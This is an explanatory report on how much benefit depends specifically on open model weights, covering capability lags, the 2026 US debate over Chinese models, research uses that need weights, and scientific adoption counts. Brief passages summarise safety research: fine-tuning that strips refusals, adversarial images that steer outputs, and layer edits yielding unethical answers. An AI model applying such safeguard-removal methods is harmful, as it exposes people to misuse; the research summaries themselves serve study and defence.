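# Measuring the counterfactual benefits of open-weight AI models

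## What does it mean for a benefit to depend on open weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Firms use open-weight models to answer customers' questions and write software, and researchers use them to study how AI systems work. Supporters credit these models with large benefits to science and business. How much of that benefit depends on open weights is a separate question, because many users could have done the same work with a model whose weights are private, or with a different open-weight model.

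A model is closed when its developer does not release the weights, as with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Customers use a closed model through an app or an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. They usually pay by the token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. The developer sets the price, receives the text of every request, and can change or retire the model.

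A downloaded copy removes those dependencies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main advantages. An organisation can run the model privately, without sending data back to its maker, and pay only for the computing. It can also adapt the model to a particular task and keep a version that nobody else can change or withdraw. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. The information company Thomson Reuters did something similar with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, Thomson Reuters "substantially retrained" Qwen to its own standards of safety, accuracy and neutrality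 and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure.

A developer can release a model's weights without making everything else about it public. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed models to fully open models, whose developers also publish the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data. Open-weight models in the narrower sense fall in between, because their weights are public but the method that produced them is not. Most well-known "open" models are of this kind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open source, requires. The missing information may not matter to a company that wants an inexpensive assistant,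 but it matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether a model had already seen the test questions.

Customers who use an open-weight model through an API can owe part of their benefit to open weights, even though they never download the model. Inference providers, companies that run models for others and charge by the token, sell this kind of access, and using it is much like using a closed model. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, told Reuters that its Chinese models "run only through approved US-based service providers". Because Alibaba published Qwen's weights, an American company can run the model and the data can stay in the United States. If Alibaba had kept the weights private, Airbnb would have had to go through Alibaba or a partner of Alibaba's choosing. Some people who do download a model, on the other hand, would have done nearly as well with a closed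 service.

### The missing half of the comparison

The counterfactual benefit of open weights is the value people get from them minus the value they would have got from the best alternative if open weights had not been available. This benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe the second value, and its size depends on which alternative one assumes.

Take a constructed example. A research group can choose among open-weight model A, open-weight model B and a closed model that it reaches through an API. Over a year, A gives the group a net value of 100, B gives 97 and the closed API gives 90. The units are arbitrary. "Net" means after the group has paid for fees, hardware and staff time, so the closed model may well be the most capable of the three and still come last. The group chooses A. What it gains from A's open weights depends on what would have taken their place:

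| What the group would have had instead | Value left to the group | Benefit credited to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| No model at all, with the work undone | 0 | 100 |
| The closed model through its API | 90 | 10 |
| The same API at a price 5 higher, because no open model competes with it | 85 | 15 |
| Open-weight model B | 97 | 3 |
| Model A released six months late, with B in the meantime | 98.5 | 1.5 |

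The group, the work and the model are the same in every row. A study that counts each paper or download as a gain in effect assumes the top row, which is rarely the realistic one.

People tend to confuse three quantities. Let V be the net value of the best option in a given set. The benefit of releasing A is V(A, B, API) − V(B, API), or 100 − 97 = 3. The benefit of open weights as a class is V(A, B, API) − V(API), or 100 − 90 = 10. The value of total use is 100, with nothing subtracted.

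Suppose the group works with medical records that may not leave the building. It can no longer use the API and has no alternative to open weights, so the benefit of open weights as a class rises from 10 to 100. The benefit of A is still 3, because B runs inside the building just as well. If the group could do part of the work by hand, for a net value of 40, the class benefit would be 60. This restriction changes the class benefit far more than any plausible difference in quality between the models would, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the kinds of work that need the weights.

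The benefits of individual releases also don't add up to the benefit of open-weight models as a class. If B alone disappeared, the group would lose nothing, since it uses A. The benefits of A and B are 3 and 0, which sum to 3, but the group would lose 10 if both disappeared. If A and B were equally good, each release would add zero and the class would still add 10. So a finding that one model's release changed little is weak evidence about the effects of banning open weights. Likewise, a finding that thousands of people rely on open weights is weak evidence about whether a developer's next release will matter.

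Which figure is relevant depends on who is deciding. A company considering whether to publish one more model should look at the 3. A legislature considering a ban on all open weights should look at the 10 for some users and the 100 for others. A ban on one country's models removes several releases but leaves others in place, so the lost benefit lies somewhere between those two cases.

The group's own benefit can never fall below zero, because the group can ignore the open models and buy the API, but other people may be harmed. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and that its developer cannot recall the copies. These harms should be assessed the same way as the benefits, including by asking what a malicious user would have done with the next best model.

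### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The value of the closed alternative depends partly on how much better closed models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates this gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

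Epoch's test is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger than its figure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models.

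Mozilla reached a similar number using data from METR, which measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of about 4.4 months. On the same fit, the task length of closed models doubles roughly every 5.5 months, so at any given moment the closed leader can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the open leader can. Mozilla concludes that closed models have an edge on tasks of eight to twelve hours, and that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. That band is tied to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and moves upward with each generation, so the ratio is the more durable part of the estimate.

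Most measurements of particular skills put open-weight models more than four months behind closed ones. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's studies, gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months in September for a test that involves reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Four months is therefore a reasonable central estimate for broad public benchmarks, but probably too low for demanding everyday work.

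Even a lag of seven months is short, which limits where the counterfactual benefit can come from. When an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, only people who cannot use an API gain a new capability, because a closed model reached that level some months earlier. Open weights add nothing for tasks that need the newest capability, since a closed model is the better choice. For tasks that models could already do several months ago, both kinds work, and the reasons to prefer an open model are its price, the control it gives and the freedom to modify it.

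Price alone can be a strong reason to choose an open-weight model. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that performed comparably and came out five months later. These figures use list prices and cover one kind of task, and estimating savings across the whole market raises separate problems. But they show how an open-weight model can have higher net value without being more capable.

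The gap between one open-weight model and the next is often even smaller. Epoch's index puts Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, at 148.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 146.5 eight weeks earlier, and GLM-5, from a third Chinese company, scored 146.6 two weeks later. The margins of error of all three overlap heavily. The closed GPT-5.2 Pro, on sale since December, scored 154.2. Index scores don't measure value to users, but these scores suggest that if only Kimi K2.5 had been missing, most users would have lost very little capability, and for many purposes the nearest substitute was another open-weight model.

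### The July 2026 letter and the American debate

The choice of alternative became a practical matter in the United States in the summer of 2026. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first version (Nvidia, 2026) had 25 signatures, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. A later copy (Microsoft, 2026) has more than two hundred, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

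The signatories claim that open weights have four broad benefits. They say open weights give startups, universities and public institutions access to advanced models, and strengthen competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers costs. They also say open weights give customers control over their data and let them avoid depending on one provider, and allow outside researchers to examine the models, find weaknesses and build defences.

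The signatories give no figures for any of these claims, and the comparisons behind them are loose. On access, they say open weights spare an organisation from having to train its own model or pay top prices even for simple work. Without open weights, few startups would train a large model from scratch. Most would buy a closed one, and not necessarily the most expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller closed model from March 2026, scores 148.7 on Epoch's index, about level with Kimi K2.5. On security, the signatories do contrast open models with closed ones, which they say can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, but they don't measure how much safer anyone is as a result. The claim about control is the easiest to defend without numbers, since an API customer cannot hold the model at any price. The signatories don't estimate how much that control is worth, or to how many customers.

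Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. He opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective, but he rejected the letter's security argument and thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Forlini observes that the companies opposing a ban had business reasons to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and firms such as Replit build products on models that others make. These interests are a reason to want the comparison that the signatories left out, though they don't make the signatories' claims false.

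The US government has so far not banned Chinese models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign companies subject to trade restrictions, but the administration held off. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, according to AsiaOne, officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

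The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made the fullest case for restriction in a joint investigation published on 20 November. The investigation found that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, customisable and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model can compete with them on both cost and quality. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

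The committees' finding concerns the second half of the subtraction. If it is right, a company that lost access to Qwen or Kimi would switch to a more expensive closed model, and its loss would be closer to the constructed example's 10 than to its 3. Brookings, which opposes a ban, also expects restrictions to raise prices and reduce choice for American buyers, and compares them to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the country. But there are American open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines.

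Usage figures cannot show how good those substitutes are. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. The ranking would be the same whether the best American open-weight model were slightly worse than its Chinese rivals or useless to users, because they would pick the Chinese model in either case. The chairmen of the two committees have also asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. If that produced a model nearly as good as the Chinese ones, restricting Chinese models would harm American users less than it would today, even if none of them had switched yet.

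## Which kinds of research cannot be done through an API?

Open weights matter most to people who cannot do their work through an API, and researchers who study AI models are the clearest case. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed several hundred papers for *The Use of Open Models in Research* to find out what researchers do with weights that they could not do with a closed model.

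The researchers began with eight families of open-weight language models, all from April 2024 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, Microsoft's Phi-3, the French Mistral, the Emirati Falcon and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. To qualify, a family needed a model among the hundred most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and at least four appearances on that site's leaderboard of test scores. Each Qwen generation missed one of these thresholds, but they included both so that the sample had some Chinese models. They then searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named a family in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to a hundred of the most cited for each family. This produced 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates.

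The researchers then removed papers that mentioned a model without using it. They also removed papers that only prompted a model, which means sending it text and studying the replies, because anyone can do that with a closed model. They kept a paper only if it contained a passage showing a use that an API would not have allowed. That left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates.

For comparison, they reviewed 195 highly cited papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models, and found 129 that used one of them. All 129 prompted the model and none fine-tuned it. OpenAI did sell a fine-tuning service, so the researchers searched for papers that had used it and found eight, all on versions of GPT-3. Adding these brought the closed-model sample to 137 papers.

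### Eight ways to use a model

Miller and colleagues sorted what they found into eight kinds of use. Five need the weights, two mostly need them, and prompting does not.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | What the researcher works on directly | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | The training method, the data and the weights as they change | To a limited extent |
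| Examination | 27% | The weights and the model's intermediate calculations | To a limited extent |
| Compression | 27% | The number and precision of the weights | No |
| Modification | 16% | The model's structure or the way it calculates | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | All or most of the weights, with a large body of new text | No |
| Combination | 8% | The weights of two or more models | No |
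| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | The device that runs the model | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | The text that goes in and comes out | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model gives the researcher control over the training method as well as the data. In 2021 a Stanford team invented prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving a large part of its weights unchanged, and demonstrated it on GPT-2. They could not have done this through an API, because customers can only use the training methods that the provider already offers. Other researchers have cited their paper more than 4,000 times. Most fine-tuning in the sample was more routine, and 149 of the 174 fine-tuning papers trained a model on new data. For instance, a team at Ohio State University assembled a chemistry dataset and trained several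 open models on it, one of which beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

Examination means reading a model's weights or the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. In one paper, researchers edited individual layers, which are the successive stages of a model's calculation, and found that even minor changes to a particular layer could lead to unethical answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers made images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. Making such an image requires the weights, because the attacker has to calculate how each small change to the image would alter the output.

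Compression removes some of a model's weights or stores them less precisely, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion, training the smaller models to imitate the originals. An API customer cannot compress a closed model this way. The customer can train a separate, smaller model to copy the closed model's answers, but needs the smaller model's weights to do so.

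Modification is a catch-all for changes to how a model works. In 2022 university researchers redesigned the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and a version of GPT-2 with the new design trained faster, ran faster and used less memory. At least seven other papers in the sample relied on their method. Continued pretraining repeats, with new text, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. One group improved GPT-2's Spanish this way, and another trained Llama-2 on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. A provider that accepts only small files of training data and updates only part of the model cannot support this work.

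Combination joins models or parts of them. Researchers at Cairo University connected a model trained to interpret chest X-rays to a language model, and the combined system drafted reports for radiologists. Hardware benchmarking, which appeared in only three papers, measures how a model runs on a particular device. One group compressed a version of Llama-3 and ran it on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone. Closed models can't be tested this way through an API because customers can't download them to their own devices.

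### What the percentages do not measure

The 67% for fine-tuning is a share of papers that the researchers had already selected for needing weights, so it does not mean that two thirds of AI research, or even of research with open-weight models, involves fine-tuning. The share of papers using an open-weight model that needed its weights cannot be calculated as 258 out of 557, or 46%, because the 299 rejected entries include both papers that never used the model and papers that only prompted it. If 100 of the 299 had only prompted a model, the share would be 72%. If 200 had, it would be 56%. Miller and colleagues' method suits their aim of learning what weights make possible, but it cannot show how often research needs them.

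The sample also leans towards research about AI. Most of the papers come from computer science, and a biologist who used Llama as a tool may not have named it in the abstract. The newest models in the sample date from April 2024. About 87% of the papers had an author at an educational institution and half had one at a company, although Miller and colleagues think this is mostly because academics publish more.

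The study identifies which methods need weights, but a group without weights might have answered the same question by another method. This is a more serious difficulty for measuring the counterfactual benefit. The Ohio State chemists could have tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI, or giving a closed model chemistry references along with each question. The result might have been worse but still useful. The inventors of prefix-tuning had no such option, though they could have trained a small model of their own. Training their own is plausible at the scale of GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, but much less so at the scale of Llama-2, which has up to 70 billion.

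The closed-model sample has the opposite bias, because it omits papers that were never written because an API prevented the research. Some published papers describe smaller obstacles. One team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan the movements of self-driving cars but could not measure how quickly the model responded, so it could not tell whether the system would work in real traffic. Another team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the bar exam but could not fully interpret the training settings it had changed.

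Researchers have nevertheless made findings through API fine-tuning. One group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which made it much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Harmless training data also weakened its safeguards. Another group fine-tuned GPT-3 and the original Llama on invented facts and found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Neither experiment required control over the training method. The first needed a capable model with safety training, which OpenAI could supply.

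### What fine-tuning services offer in 2026

Miller and colleagues judged each fine-tuning paper against OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In June 2025, customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data and choose among three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning rewards it for answers that score well. Customers could adjust three settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and follow a few measures of progress. They could not see which weights had changed or use their own training method.

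Most of the fine-tuning papers needed more than APIs offered, but some API limits vary by provider and change over time. Some papers exceeded the data limit, which OpenAI had halved from one gigabyte while the study was under way. Google Cloud has allowed a gigabyte, or ten million text examples, for its closed Gemini models. OpenAI also added direct preference optimisation too late for the papers in the sample to use it, so Miller and colleagues counted that method as needing weights, although a group starting in mid-2025 could have used the API for it.

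OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July OpenAI stopped new training by organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new training job. The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's own products. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. Anyone who wants to repeat the GPT-3.5 experiments on a newer model will need open weights or another company's service.

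Google still offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models. Customers can set the number of passes over the training data and the size of the adapter, a small set of additional weights that Google trains while leaving the original ones fixed, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. For open models such as Llama 3.1, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also describes full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Google therefore gives customers more control over tuning these open models than over tuning Gemini.

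Amazon has gone further with a closed model. *Amazon Nova Forge*, from its cloud division AWS, describes a subscription service that gives customers access to checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Customers can mix their own data with data Amazon has selected, and can use their own systems to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. AWS also lists continued pretraining, which Miller and colleagues had classed as impossible without open weights, so a company can now get a model trained extensively on its own documents from a closed developer. The service is a weaker substitute for research, because customers train and host the models on AWS and can only start from the checkpoints Amazon provides. The customers AWS features are companies, including Reddit and Sony.

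Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, gives users much more freedom by letting them write the training program themselves, including the formula that scores the model's errors (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). They then send four kinds of command to the company's computers: generate text, calculate how the weights should change, change them, and save the result. In the CSET sample, researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton devised a simpler way to train models on human preferences that they could not test through any closed API. They probably could have tested it on Tinker without owning any hardware.

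However, the models on Tinker are open-weight, including Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. Researchers can use Tinker instead of downloading the weights, but Tinker still depends on developers releasing them. If the other developers had kept their weights private, Thinking Machines could have offered only its own model, Inkling.

### Could supervised access replace downloads?

Researchers can also examine a model's internals remotely. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, eDIF. Both let researchers read the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free, without running the models themselves. A closed developer could offer selected researchers the same kind of access to its own models, under supervision.

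Such a scheme would let researchers study the most capable models while the developer could still monitor use and block anyone who abused the access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this control among the benefits of APIs. The scheme would also spare researchers the cost of hardware. The paper estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processing units (GPUs), or $300,000 at the model's original precision, not counting servers. Full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, which means about 41 GPUs and $1 million at the paper's prices. Most university groups would therefore have to use a model of that size remotely, even though its weights are public. But most models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights and could run on one GPU or a small cluster.

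The main obstacle is that developers have little reason to offer so much access. Miller and colleagues note that wider access exposes more of a company's intellectual property, and Solaiman and colleagues note that attackers can use APIs to steal information about a model. The original GPT-3 API let researchers look up the probability that the model gave to any word they chose, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that still allows this.

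Researchers would also depend on the developer. A developer that grants access can refuse researchers whose findings it expects to dislike, and a second group can check a result only if the developer gives that group access too. The developer can also change the terms during a project, as OpenAI did twice while Miller and colleagues were working on their study. Having an outside body decide who gets access, and a promise to keep access open for a fixed period, would reduce these risks. It is uncertain whether developers would agree to either.

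Some research would need a copy of the weights even under generous API rules. Testing a model on a phone requires the weights to be on the phone. Merging two companies' models requires both sets of weights in one place, which rivals would be unlikely to arrange. Researchers could test a compression technique remotely, but nobody else could run the compressed model on cheap hardware without downloading it. Compression, combination and hardware benchmarking appear in 27%, 8% and 1% of the CSET papers, so between 27% and 36% of the papers did at least one, depending on overlap. That is a rough estimate of how much of this research would still need downloads if closed developers offered everything else. It leaves out the benefit to later researchers when a team publishes its model, as the Nvidia and Cairo teams did.

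### Which conclusions can a closed model support?

An experiment can be run through an API and still give unreliable results. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models undermine research claims about language models themselves in three ways.

One obstacle to research through an API is the versioning problem. A finding about a model is useful only if the model stays the same, but companies change their models, sometimes without notice. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A provider could fix this by letting customers choose an exact version and keeping old versions available. OpenAI sells dated versions but also retires them, normally with at least six months' notice.

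Researchers who test a product such as ChatGPT face a credit assignment problem, because the product is more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. If the product does arithmetic well, researchers cannot tell whether the model learned arithmetic or the company attached a calculator. With the weights, they can run the model alone.

The information restriction problem is that closed products return text and little else. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands everyday objects, and gives it a story in which a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with something. Leaves would work and water would not. With the weights, the researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A closed model may answer "clothes", which doesn't show whether it can tell the two apart. The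 researcher could ask it directly which filling makes more sense, but that also tests its ability to answer questions. Earlier studies suggest that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so this workaround could overstate how well closed models understand objects compared with open ones.

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models where these problems do little damage. A single success proves that some system can do a task. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. And a study of how ChatGPT affects its users has to use ChatGPT. They think closed models could in principle be adequate for measuring a model's abilities, comparing models or explaining behaviour from outputs, but only if providers fix the relevant problems. They consider closed models useless for explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings.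 They advise reviewers to treat unjustified reliance on closed models as grounds for rejecting a paper.

That advice seems right for a study that typed questions into a chat website and generalised from the answers. It is less convincing for work through an API, because the paper defines a closed model as a system that returns only text, and some APIs also offer dated versions and a few output probabilities. The paper's table of conclusions allows for closed models whose providers solve the problems, and a careful study of a dated version already avoids some of them.

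Researchers who want to understand the most capable systems also have little choice but to study closed models. Michaelov and colleagues reply that high reported performance is not in itself a reason to prefer a closed model. This is a good reply when the claim is about language models in general. But when the question is whether a particular closed product is safe, an open-weight model is only a stand-in that trails by several months, and the assumption that the two behave alike needs its own evidence.

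Researchers keep most of the scientific advantage of open weights when they use the models on someone else's computers. Michaelov and colleagues say that companies hosting open-weight models solve the versioning problem, and that some provide probabilities. Researchers still have to report the software and hardware, since these can also change a model's behaviour.

### Weights without training data

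Even with the weights, a researcher may not be able to find out why a model behaves as it does. If a model gives a biased answer, the weights can help locate the calculation that produced it, but the cause may lie in the text the model learned from. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its training data, so Miller and colleagues could only measure what weights make possible without that data.

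Researchers cannot tell from the weights whether a model saw the test questions during training, so Michaelov and colleagues advise them to choose fully documented models where they can. Research on how a skill develops may also need checkpoints from different points in training, or several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. A few fully open models, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also supply checkpoints.

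James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he argues that without the data and code, outsiders cannot study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, check how fairly it represents different populations, or test new designs at large scale. The first two do depend on the data, but testing new designs at scale also takes an enormous amount of computing, which publishing the data would not provide.

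Missing data can hamper people who only want to adapt a model. Training on new text can make a model forget what it knew, and one remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, which users of most open-weight models do not have. Amazon makes this argument for Nova Forge, which offers suitable data to mix in, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Experience at Thomson Reuters suggests that the lack of original data adds work and risk but does not stop a company with the staff to deal with it. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company first tried light fine-tuning of commercial models, which improved the tasks it cared about but damaged other abilities. It then continued the pretraining of an open-weight model on its own documents, followed by several more stages of training.

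The benefit of publishing data is thus a separate quantity, equal to the value researchers get from a fully open model minus what they would get if only its weights were public. This difference may be close to zero for research on compressing a model, but it may be nearly all the value for research that traces a bias to its source in the training text, where another release of weights alone would add almost nothing. Few capable models are fully open, so researchers who need the data also have fewer substitutes when one is missing. A new fully open model could therefore add more to this kind of research than a more capable model released as weights alone, even if far fewer people downloaded it.

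## How many scientific papers use open-weight models, and what do the counts show?

The CSET review could not show how often research across science relies on open weights. Two much larger studies come closer to showing this. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, traced half a million papers that cite AI models of any kind. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. Both found open-weight models in wide use, but neither shows what the researchers would have used without them.

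### From a model's name to evidence of use

Citation counts include papers that name a model without using it. A biologist may cite GPT-4 as an example of recent progress, and an engineer may cite the paper that introduced a model to credit one of the paper's ideas. The counts also miss researchers who use a model without citing anything, which is easy to do when the developer announced the model in a blog post. To establish use, someone has to check that the name refers to the model and that the researchers ran it in their own study. For questions about weights, it also matters whether they changed the model.

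Dunivin's search shows how many papers drop out during the search process. It used a dictionary of 98 model families (lines of related models, such as GPT or Llama).

| Test | Papers left |
|---|---|
| The text contains what looks like a language model's name | 339,787 |
| The name does refer to the model | 220,844 |
| The authors used the model themselves | 178,531 |
| The use went beyond help with writing and similar chores | 167,451 |
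| The paper appeared between January 2023 and June 2026 | 157,446 |

More than a third of the papers failed the second test, because model names such as "solar", "falcon" and "gemini" have other meanings. The fourth test removed papers that mentioned a model only in a disclosure statement, typically about using ChatGPT to polish the English. Overall, about half of the papers that contained a model's name had used the model in their research.

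There were too many papers to read by hand, so Dunivin labelled 150 passages according to whether they used a model or only mentioned one, checked that a DeepSeek model gave similar answers, and had DeepSeek label 1,500 more. Dunivin then trained SciBERT, a small model for scientific text, on these passages and used it to sort the whole collection. SciBERT matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time, and DeepSeek had matched the human labels 92% of the time, so the counts include errors from both stages.

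Trišović and colleagues at MIT selected 1,629 foundation models, which are models trained for general use that others can apply or adapt, from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They found 522,248 papers citing at least one of them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify each citing sentence, with its neighbouring sentences as context, as a background reference, use of the model with its weights unchanged, or further training of the model. They counted a paper as adopting a model if at least one sentence showed unchanged use or further training, and as customising it if at least one sentence showed further training.

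On this measure, counting citations overstates adoption by 160%, because for every ten papers that adopt a foundation model, another sixteen cite one only as background. The corrected totals for 2024 show a similar ratio. That year, 2.5% of all publications cited a foundation model as background, 1.1% used one unchanged and 0.3% customised one.

Under the one-sentence rule, a paper that cites a model often is more likely to be wrongly counted, because each citing sentence is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. The classifier mislabelled about 4.6% of background sentences as use or customisation. If its errors were independent, a paper with ten background sentences would have a 38% chance of at least one false label. Trišović and colleagues therefore checked samples by hand and reduced their totals by the number of errors they expected. They also gave extra weight to the open-access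 papers they could read, to represent those they could not, and left fields such as law, history and education out of their main results because they could read too few papers in them.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), a later study of 62 language models, found an even wider gap between citation and use. Of 108,514 papers that cited one of the models, 22,504 adopted it, or about one in five. Some of that gap comes from classifier error, because the classifier caught only 57.6% of the sentences that described adoption. It would usually still count a paper with three such sentences, but it would miss a paper with only one about four times in ten.

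### What scientists adopt

Trišović and colleagues find that about 78% of the models adopted since 2019 are open-weight. Researchers trained the model further in 40% of open adoptions, compared with 18% of closed ones.

The 18% is surprisingly high, since the CSET review found very few papers that had fine-tuned a closed model. Developers' own staff, who can train models that outsiders cannot download, may account for some of the 18%, but some is probably misclassification. If so, the 40% for open models probably contains similar errors.

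Use of closed models grew by 423% between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open-weight models. But closed models started from almost nothing, since OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020, so open-weight models were still well ahead in 2023.

Vision models, which classify or interpret images, make up 62% of this adoption, though the share of language models is growing. The most popular model in medicine, physics and engineering is ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, and the average model was more than five years old when a paper in those fields used it. These models are also small. The average in engineering has 57 million weights, far fewer than the largest GPT-2.

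A hospital team that adapts ResNet-152 to its own scans could switch to another open vision model or, because the design is public and the model is small, train a similar one itself. For small vision models, these options are usually better than a closed API. The results might be worse than with the original model, especially if the team has few scans to learn from, but its work could continue. For this large part of science, removing any one model's weights would probably cause little loss, but removing all of them would mean many teams had to spend time and money training their own.

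Fields where open-weight models make up a similar share of adoption can differ greatly in how often they customise them. In papers from 2019 to 2024, open-weight models made up 89% of adoption in chemistry and 86% in linguistics, but 47% of the linguistics papers customised a model, compared with 13% of the chemistry papers. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, accounted for more than half of chemistry's adoption, and most chemists use it as it is.

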